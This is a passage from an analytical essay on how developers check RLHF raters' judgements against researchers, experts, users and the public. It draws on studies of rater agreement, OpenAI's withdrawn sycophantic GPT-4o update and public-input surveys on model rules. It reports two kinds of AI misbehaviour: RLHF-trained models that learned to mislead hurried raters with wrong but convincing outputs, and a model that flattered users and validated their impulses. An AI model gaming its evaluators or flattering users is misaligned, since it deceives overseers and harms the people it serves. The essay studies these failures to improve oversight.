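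Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment or any of the human judging. They also found that shortened texts affected about a third of the problems in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming model's reward depended only on whether its program passed the two easiest official tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the training targeted a known weakness fairly directly.

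The dispute over how often RLHF produces misleading outputs has less bearing on how well people judge such outputs. The raters had the full passage and could run the programs, yet they still approved about half or more of the wrong outputs from the trained models.

### Why equally hurried researchers would have agreed

The published correlations suggest that if the developer had checked these raters by having researchers judge the same programs, also in ten minutes each, the researchers would have agreed with the raters more closely than the official results did. Two raters' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63, but a rater's verdict correlated with the official result at only 0.49.

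If raters' mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two raters would be the product of each rater's correlation with the truth, 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual figure is much higher, so if all the correlations come from similar programs, the raters must have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they ran the same kind of test. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest official tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct.

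Researchers who worked the same way would have matched the raters about as well as the raters matched each other, so their noise-corrected agreement would have been about 1, the best possible result, despite the shared error. Adding more raters wouldn't have helped much. By Spearman's correction, even the average verdict of a very large group would correlate with the truth at only 0.49/√0.63, or about 0.62.

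The agreement rate can rise as judgement gets worse. With the general reward model, raters approved 47% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 70% afterwards. If researchers had been fooled equally often but independently, the two groups would have agreed on 50% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 58% afterwards. For wrong programs, the same calculation gives a fall in agreement from 58% to 50%, which a developer might have blamed on careless raters.

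The researchers would probably have needed time most of all, since the people who set the correct answers for the reading task had no time limit. However, Wen and colleagues doubt that a developer would notice the problem by spot-checking a few outputs. They write that anyone could miss it, including themselves and their readers.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

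OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives much more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

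Three kinds of check had come back before the release:

| Check | What it indicated | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good | None of them measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | The measures weren't detailed enough to reveal sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style |

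OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a subjective impression. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

The expert testers were right, although a much larger body of numerical evidence pointed the other way. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, including its rule against sycophancy, and they spent a long time with each new model. A user who gives a thumbs-up judges one response, often about their own life, and may enjoy being flattered. Someone who has read many of the model's responses can more easily notice that it flatters everybody. If OpenAI had graded its experts by how well they matched users' immediate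 choices, it would have marked them down for noticing the problem.

This supports keeping a role for the researchers' judgement, especially when it conflicts with what people pick in the moment. But it is one case, and we know about it because the warning was justified. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt that an update was slightly off when nothing was wrong. If they felt that way about every bad update and one in ten good ones, their unease would multiply the odds that an update was bad by ten. If they felt that way about half of the good ones, it would only double those odds. OpenAI could measure this by recording testers' verdicts before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

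The experts' impressions also came from long, open-ended sessions. Researchers who label two responses side by side for an agreement check see much less of a model's behaviour, so the GPT-4o case is weaker support for trusting their labels. By the Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Some of the corrective evidence therefore came from users, who had also supplied the misleading evidence before the release.

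### Testing researchers with known answers

A developer could run OpenAI's planted-bug experiment on its own researchers. Suppose a researcher reviews code containing 100 planted bugs and finds 60 of them, along with 30 bugs that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, those 30 are about 60% of the unplanted bugs, and the researcher missed about 20 more. In OpenAI's data the planted bugs were harder to spot than those that raters had already caught, so the researcher might have missed fewer than 20. The developer would also have to include some correct code, because a researcher who objected to everything would find every planted bug.

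The method works for any error that someone can insert and describe, such as a wrong date in a summary or a false quotation. It can show that researchers miss a particular kind of error only if someone has thought to plant that kind. If OpenAI had tested its staff with planted bugs before the GPT-4o update, it would not have learned whether they could recognize sycophancy.

### Specialists and sandwiching

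When nobody can plant a realistic error, specialists who know the subject better than the researchers can still check the researchers' judgement. In a design called sandwiching, a model knows more about a subject than its supervisors but less than a group of specialists. The supervisors work without consulting the specialists, perhaps with help from an AI system, and the specialists then grade the result. Sandwiching is usually meant to test a method of supervision while there are still people who can check the results, but it also tests the researchers' judgement if they act as the supervisors.

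For example, researchers could pick the better answer in each pair of medical answers, and several doctors could then label the same pairs. A researcher who often prefers answers that the doctors call dangerous is a poor standard for raters on medical questions, no matter how often other researchers agree with that researcher.

McAleese and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people working with a model answered exam and reading-comprehension questions more accurately than either did alone. This suggests that researchers who do badly in a test of their judgement may improve with a model's help. But McAleese and colleagues' own critic models gave no significant help on hard programming problems, so a developer should measure the improvement before relying on it.

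The disagreements among the professionals in *GDPval* showed that a single specialist's choice is too noisy to overrule a researcher. Specialists who know more than the model will also become harder to find as models improve. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help.

### Asking the same researcher twice

Repeat labelling takes less work than either of these tests. A researcher labels the same comparisons again some weeks later, with the two outputs in each comparison swapped, and the developer counts how often the researcher picks the same output.

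In 2020, two OpenAI researchers agreed on 73% of summaries, or 0.46 after correcting for chance. Suppose each researcher had repeated 80% of their own choices, or 0.6 after the same correction. Dividing 0.46 by 0.6 gives 0.77, which is below 1, so slips alone would not explain the disagreement and the researchers' standards would also have differed. If they had repeated only 73% of their choices, the ratio would be 1, and slips alone could explain the disagreement.

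How often researchers repeat their earlier choices sets an upper limit on how reliable they can be. If a researcher contradicts their earlier choice on 20% of pairs, they were wrong at least once on each of those pairs, provided that one output really is better. But a researcher who repeats every choice may be making the same mistake each time, such as always preferring a confident tone. Remembering the earlier answers also makes people look more consistent than they are.

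Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistent answers leaned in one direction. If researchers' inconsistent answers did too, averaging over many labels would not remove the bias. Repeat labelling would reveal the inconsistency but not which answer was right.

### Judgement after reflection or debate

A developer can also compare researchers' quick labels with the choices they make after hours of reading, checking and argument. If the researchers often change their minds, their quick labels are a poor record of their own views, and raters shouldn't lose their jobs for failing to match them. This comparison could have been useful in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where people with plenty of time set the correct answers and hurried raters often got them wrong.

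In a debate, two people or two models argue for opposite answers before a judge decides. Each side has a reason to point out the other's invented statistics, which the raters in the reading task had to find for themselves. McAleese and colleagues cite work on the same kind of reading questions in which judges were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. They also suspect that a debate of several rounds may work much better than a single critique.

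That evidence comes from questions with correct answers, where somebody can check whether the debate helped. On other questions, people may give in to the better speaker. This could also have happened when OpenAI's researchers discussed summaries and reached 95% agreement.

### Matters of fact and matters of taste

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | How often researchers miss errors of a given kind | Whether they miss errors that nobody thought to plant |
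| Specialists | Where researchers lack knowledge | Whose taste is better |
| Repeat labelling | How often a researcher's choices change | Whether a stable choice is right |
| Reflection or debate | Whether quick labels match considered ones | Whether the considered view is right |

The first two tests can prove a researcher wrong because their questions have answers that do not depend on who is judging. One such question is whether a link is dead, and Anthropic's raters often accepted dead links.

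Many comparisons mix questions of this kind with questions of taste. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more often about whether a review mentioned a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Raters often disagreed about which of two reviews was better overall, particularly when nobody had told them what the bug was. They disagreed even though the reviews were of code, which McAleese and colleagues had chosen partly because it is more objective than conversation.

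Some questions that look like matters of taste have a best answer. A longer review catches more real bugs but also contains more imaginary ones, so two researchers might reasonably prefer different lengths. But if the purpose is to help raters produce better training data, one length will work best. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would collect separate training data at each setting and compare the results, but that this would be far too expensive.

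Other disagreements would remain after all these experiments. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem. One response praises it warmly, and the other points out a weak ending. If the warm response wrongly claims that the poem follows a strict metre, the researcher can prove the error. But if both responses are accurate, and the user still prefers the first while knowing that it is kinder than a critic would be, these tests could not show that a researcher who chose the second was mistaken. The researcher may have a good reason for the choice, such as OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, but the user can reject that rule without getting any facts wrong.

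## Developers' rules compared with what users and the public prefer

A developer can find out how many people agree with a rule, such as OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, but no test with known answers can show whether the rule is good. OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked about 1,000 people how a model should behave, and in both cases respondents agreed with much of what the company had already written. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's rules, while OpenAI treated the answers as advice and turned down some popular requests.

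### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 invented requests where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request, participants ranked four responses by their own preference, without having read the Model Spec, and explained why. A model had written three of the responses to represent different opinions about how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

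To compare the rankings with its rules, OpenAI built an AI grader that ranked the same four responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the grader about 80% of the time when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

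The 80% figure measures how often people agreed with one model's reading of the Model Spec. Another grader might have given a different figure, since the three AI judges that Zhang and colleagues tested often disagreed about the same document. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its grader read the rules. The grader may agree with people partly because it has learned what people like, regardless of what the Model Spec says. OpenAI could measure this by having the grader rank the responses again without the Model Spec and seeing how much the agreement falls.

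### Popular requests that OpenAI turned down

OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the grader's rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the rankings and explanations and drafted proposals by hand. This was slower but caught subtler points, for instance that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed every proposal internally.

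OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something the existing principles already supported. One clarification it adopted concerned political persuasion. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the results by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the old text allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new text allows such content if it is written for a broad or unspecified audience, even if it concerns a particular politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

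LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports two other proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individualized targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which matched OpenAI's earlier intentions, but the company postponed it to do more research and product work on safeguards.

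In both cases, OpenAI objected because of risks that participants had not been asked to consider. Someone ranking one tailored campaign message cannot see the effect of a campaign sending millions of them. OpenAI also noted that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. This is a good reason not to count the rankings as votes, but it is also a weakness of the survey, because OpenAI could have explained these risks to participants and asked them again. It did not show them its final proposals either.

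### The 2026 follow-up and the difference between users and the public

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), OpenAI's researchers reused the survey's requests and the criteria that participants had written or rated, but did not consult people about the Model Spec again. They scored responses by how well each one met the criteria and tested the scores against new rankings of responses to 140 of the requests. Of the 982 people who supplied these rankings, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new.

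The scores predicted which of two responses an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time. They matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, because combining people's rankings removes some of the noise. The 80% from 2025 may also depend on whether it refers to individual or combined rankings. If it is the share of pairs that an individual participant and the grader put in the same order, its chance-corrected value is 0.6. By the inequality in the first section, two participants must then have agreed on at least 68% of pairs, even if the grader was perfectly consistent. That would be surprisingly close to the 72% for OpenAI's trained raters on Reddit summaries, given that these participants were untrained strangers judging contested requests. Some of the responses may have been better written than others, or the 80% may refer to a combined ranking, which is easier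 to match.

One of the requests in *CoVal* also shows why "what people want" is ambiguous. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Hitzig and colleagues reduced the participants' criteria for this request to four. Under one, the model should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions. Under another, it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A model would struggle to do both. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably prefer a response that left out this affirmation, even if most of the public approved of it. A developer that wants to defer to people must therefore choose whether to follow the user's preferences or the public's.

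Hitzig and colleagues admit that their shorter lists of criteria often reflect the dominant views among participants. They also published the full lists, in which some criteria contradict each other. For example, when a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context.

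### Rules written by the public

Anthropic had asked the public for rules instead of rankings. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into technology, on a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that about 1,000 Americans used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. Anthropic sought a sample that roughly represented US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Its sample therefore had a better claim than OpenAI's to represent a particular population, but it covered only one country.

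Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports roughly 50% overlap between the public's principles and the company's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The other half doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement, since a principle may be missing from the public's list because nobody thought to propose it.

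In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the public's constitution and compared it with one trained on the developer's principles. They found that the public model was less biased on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and performed about equally well on other tasks. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the subject positively instead of refusing.

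So a developer can use the public's rules without an obvious loss of quality. The results are weaker evidence that the model behaves as the participants wanted, because other researchers designed the bias test and chose what counts as bias. A more direct test would show participants unlabeled responses from both models and count how often they preferred those from the model trained on their own rules.

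Each company's method might have filled a gap in the other's. People who vote for impartiality may disagree about what it requires in a particular conversation. When people rank particular responses instead, the company has to infer which rule they are applying. A developer could ask the same people to do both and check whether their rankings follow from the rules they voted for.

### Labels from the person who asked

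Search companies face a similar problem, because the raters they pay to judge whether a web page answers somebody else's search may misunderstand what the searcher wanted. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft therefore used real searchers' judgements of their own results, called first-party labels, as the standard. They chose instructions for an AI grader by how well its labels matched the searchers', and found that the grader then did better than paid raters. Careful feedback from searchers is too scarce to label everything, but a small amount is enough to test a grader.

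For an assistant, the equivalent label would come from the person who made the request. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI trains reward models on the users' choices.

First-party labels would let a developer test its researchers as well as its raters. Users could label a sample of pairs and give permission for others to read the conversations. Researchers and raters could then label the same pairs without seeing the users' choices. If raters matched users more often than researchers did, teaching the raters to match the researchers would make the labels a worse record of what users want. The developer could not calculate noise-corrected agreement in the usual way, because only the person who made a request can supply a first-party label for it. It would have to ask the same user again later and see how often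 the choice changed.

Users know what they wanted, but they often cannot tell whether an answer is true. A tenant may be happy with a fluent summary that gives the wrong deadline until they miss the real one, so the developer would learn more by asking them a few weeks later. Immediate ratings can also reward flattery, as they did in the 2025 GPT-4o update.

The users who respond may not be typical either. Suppose 60% of users prefer an accurate response and 40% prefer a flattering one, but those who like flattery are three times as likely to submit a rating. The flattering response will then be preferred in 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or two-thirds, of the ratings. Asking a random sample of users and following up with those who don't answer would help, but collecting more ratings in the same way would not.

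First-party labels also reflect only the interests of the person giving them. Someone who asks for a message tailored to frighten a particular group of voters is the best judge of whether it is useful, but those voters might reasonably want a say in whether the model writes it.

### Should the developer own the standard?

Some argue that the developer should decide how its model behaves because it is responsible for the consequences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* gives the argument in terms of raters' roles. If raters only extend the developer's judgement, the developer remains fully responsible for what the model learns, but if they provide evidence or exercise authority, it becomes less clear who should answer for any harm. On this view, raters should be judged by their agreement with the researchers, because a company that is responsible for a policy needs to know whether its workers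 are applying it.

Coyne also argues from ownership that a company's interest in its reputation, and perhaps in free speech, gives it some right to decide how its product talks. He finds this fairly persuasive for matters of style. If a company prefers a neutral, formal tone to an excited one, outsiders have no moral claim to be consulted.

But these arguments support the company's adopted policy, which may differ from the labels of two or three researchers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. If a researcher's label conflicts with that text, a rater who does the job correctly by following the text will still lose a point on an agreement test. The accountability argument therefore favours gold sets that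 the responsible people have checked against the policy.

Critics object that a small group of employees should not set norms for a product that so many people use. Coyne warns that the extension role risks elitism and paternalism because it gives these decisions to an arbitrary few. The companies partly agree. Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, open their paper by claiming that developers should not be the only ones deciding how models behave, and OpenAI introduced its survey with a similar statement.

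A developer can take full responsibility for a rule that most of the people it affects would reject, but that doesn't make the rule right. Accountability also requires that outsiders can see the rule and object to it. OpenAI gives this as a reason for publishing its Model Spec, which lets readers tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a mistake or a deliberate choice. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* similarly argues that written principles are easier for the public to oversee than traditional training methods. A private set of researchers' labels gives outsiders much less to criticise, even if raters match it perfectly.

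For political controversies, Coyne goes further and recommends that developers seek binding input from the community. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

OpenAI's survey is an awkward case for this proposal because many participants wanted more tailored political content, and a binding vote might have required OpenAI to provide a tool for manipulating voters. Coyne could fairly reply that the survey did not qualify, because its participants were not a random or representative sample of any public, and that he does not think such authority should be unlimited. But a representative group could make the same choice if it ranked single responses without hearing about the risks, so a developer that wants to be bound by the public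 should also give participants time to discuss the evidence.

### How screening removes dissent

Critics also worry that a developer who selects raters for agreement with its researchers excludes the people most likely to notice its mistakes. The 40-item test described in the section on InstructGPT, which had a pass mark of 30, gives an idea of how large this effect could be.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants match the researchers on 80% of comparisons. The other 20 are equally careful and apply the same standard to five-sixths of the comparisons, but they favour the opposite response on the remaining sixth, perhaps because they recognise an insult that the researchers miss. They match the researchers on 80% of the comparisons where they apply the same standard and 20% of the rest, or 70% overall. Applicants with an 80% match rate have an 84% chance of passing, and those with a 70% match rate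 have a 31% chance. About 67 of the 80 and 6 of the 20 therefore pass, so the dissenters make up 20% of applicants but only about 8% of those hired.

The developer cannot use the test score to distinguish these 20 people from careless applicants who also match 70% of the time. It could tell the two groups apart by looking at where the mismatches fall and asking applicants to explain a few. Careless mistakes will be scattered, while the dissenters' mismatches will be mostly in comparisons that contain the insult.

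Whether losing these people matters depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes a representative group, which roughly matches the population's make-up, from a diverse one, whose members differ in a wide range of relevant ways.

| What the raters are for | Does the make-up of the group matter? |
|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | No. A group that resembles the developers is to be expected |
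| Evidence about what a community thinks | Yes. It should normally be representative |
| Evidence about facts, such as who a response would harm | Yes, but diversity matters more than matching proportions |
| Authority to decide for the public | Yes. It should be representative and randomly chosen |

The third row shows why a small minority of raters can be worth including even if they would barely affect a poll's result. People in a particular situation may be the only ones who can foresee how a response would hurt them. On Coyne's account, complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced if the raters' role is only to extend the developer's judgement. Critics can still object that the developer chose that role for a question on which other people deserved a say.

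### Shifting responsibility onto raters

A developer can also present raters as independent while controlling what they choose. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting "agency laundering" from earlier work on information technology. The developer implies that it deferred to experts or representatives of the public, but it selected those people for agreement with its researchers, coached them on difficult cases or overruled them when they disagreed. If the model then causes harm, the raters seem to share the blame for the developer's decisions.

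The published record does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic did this deliberately. Ouyang and colleagues stated that the researchers' own preferences had shaped InstructGPT, and OpenAI described which popular proposals it had rejected in 2025 and why. It also listed the legitimacy of a partly automated process among the survey's limitations. Coyne's concern applies more to how people later use the results. If a company hired raters because they agreed with its researchers, "raters preferred our model" is partly the company's opinion of its own product, though it sounds like an independent verdict. Similarly, OpenAI could fairly cite the 80% as a sign that its rules are not eccentric, but not as a reason to hold someone else responsible for them.
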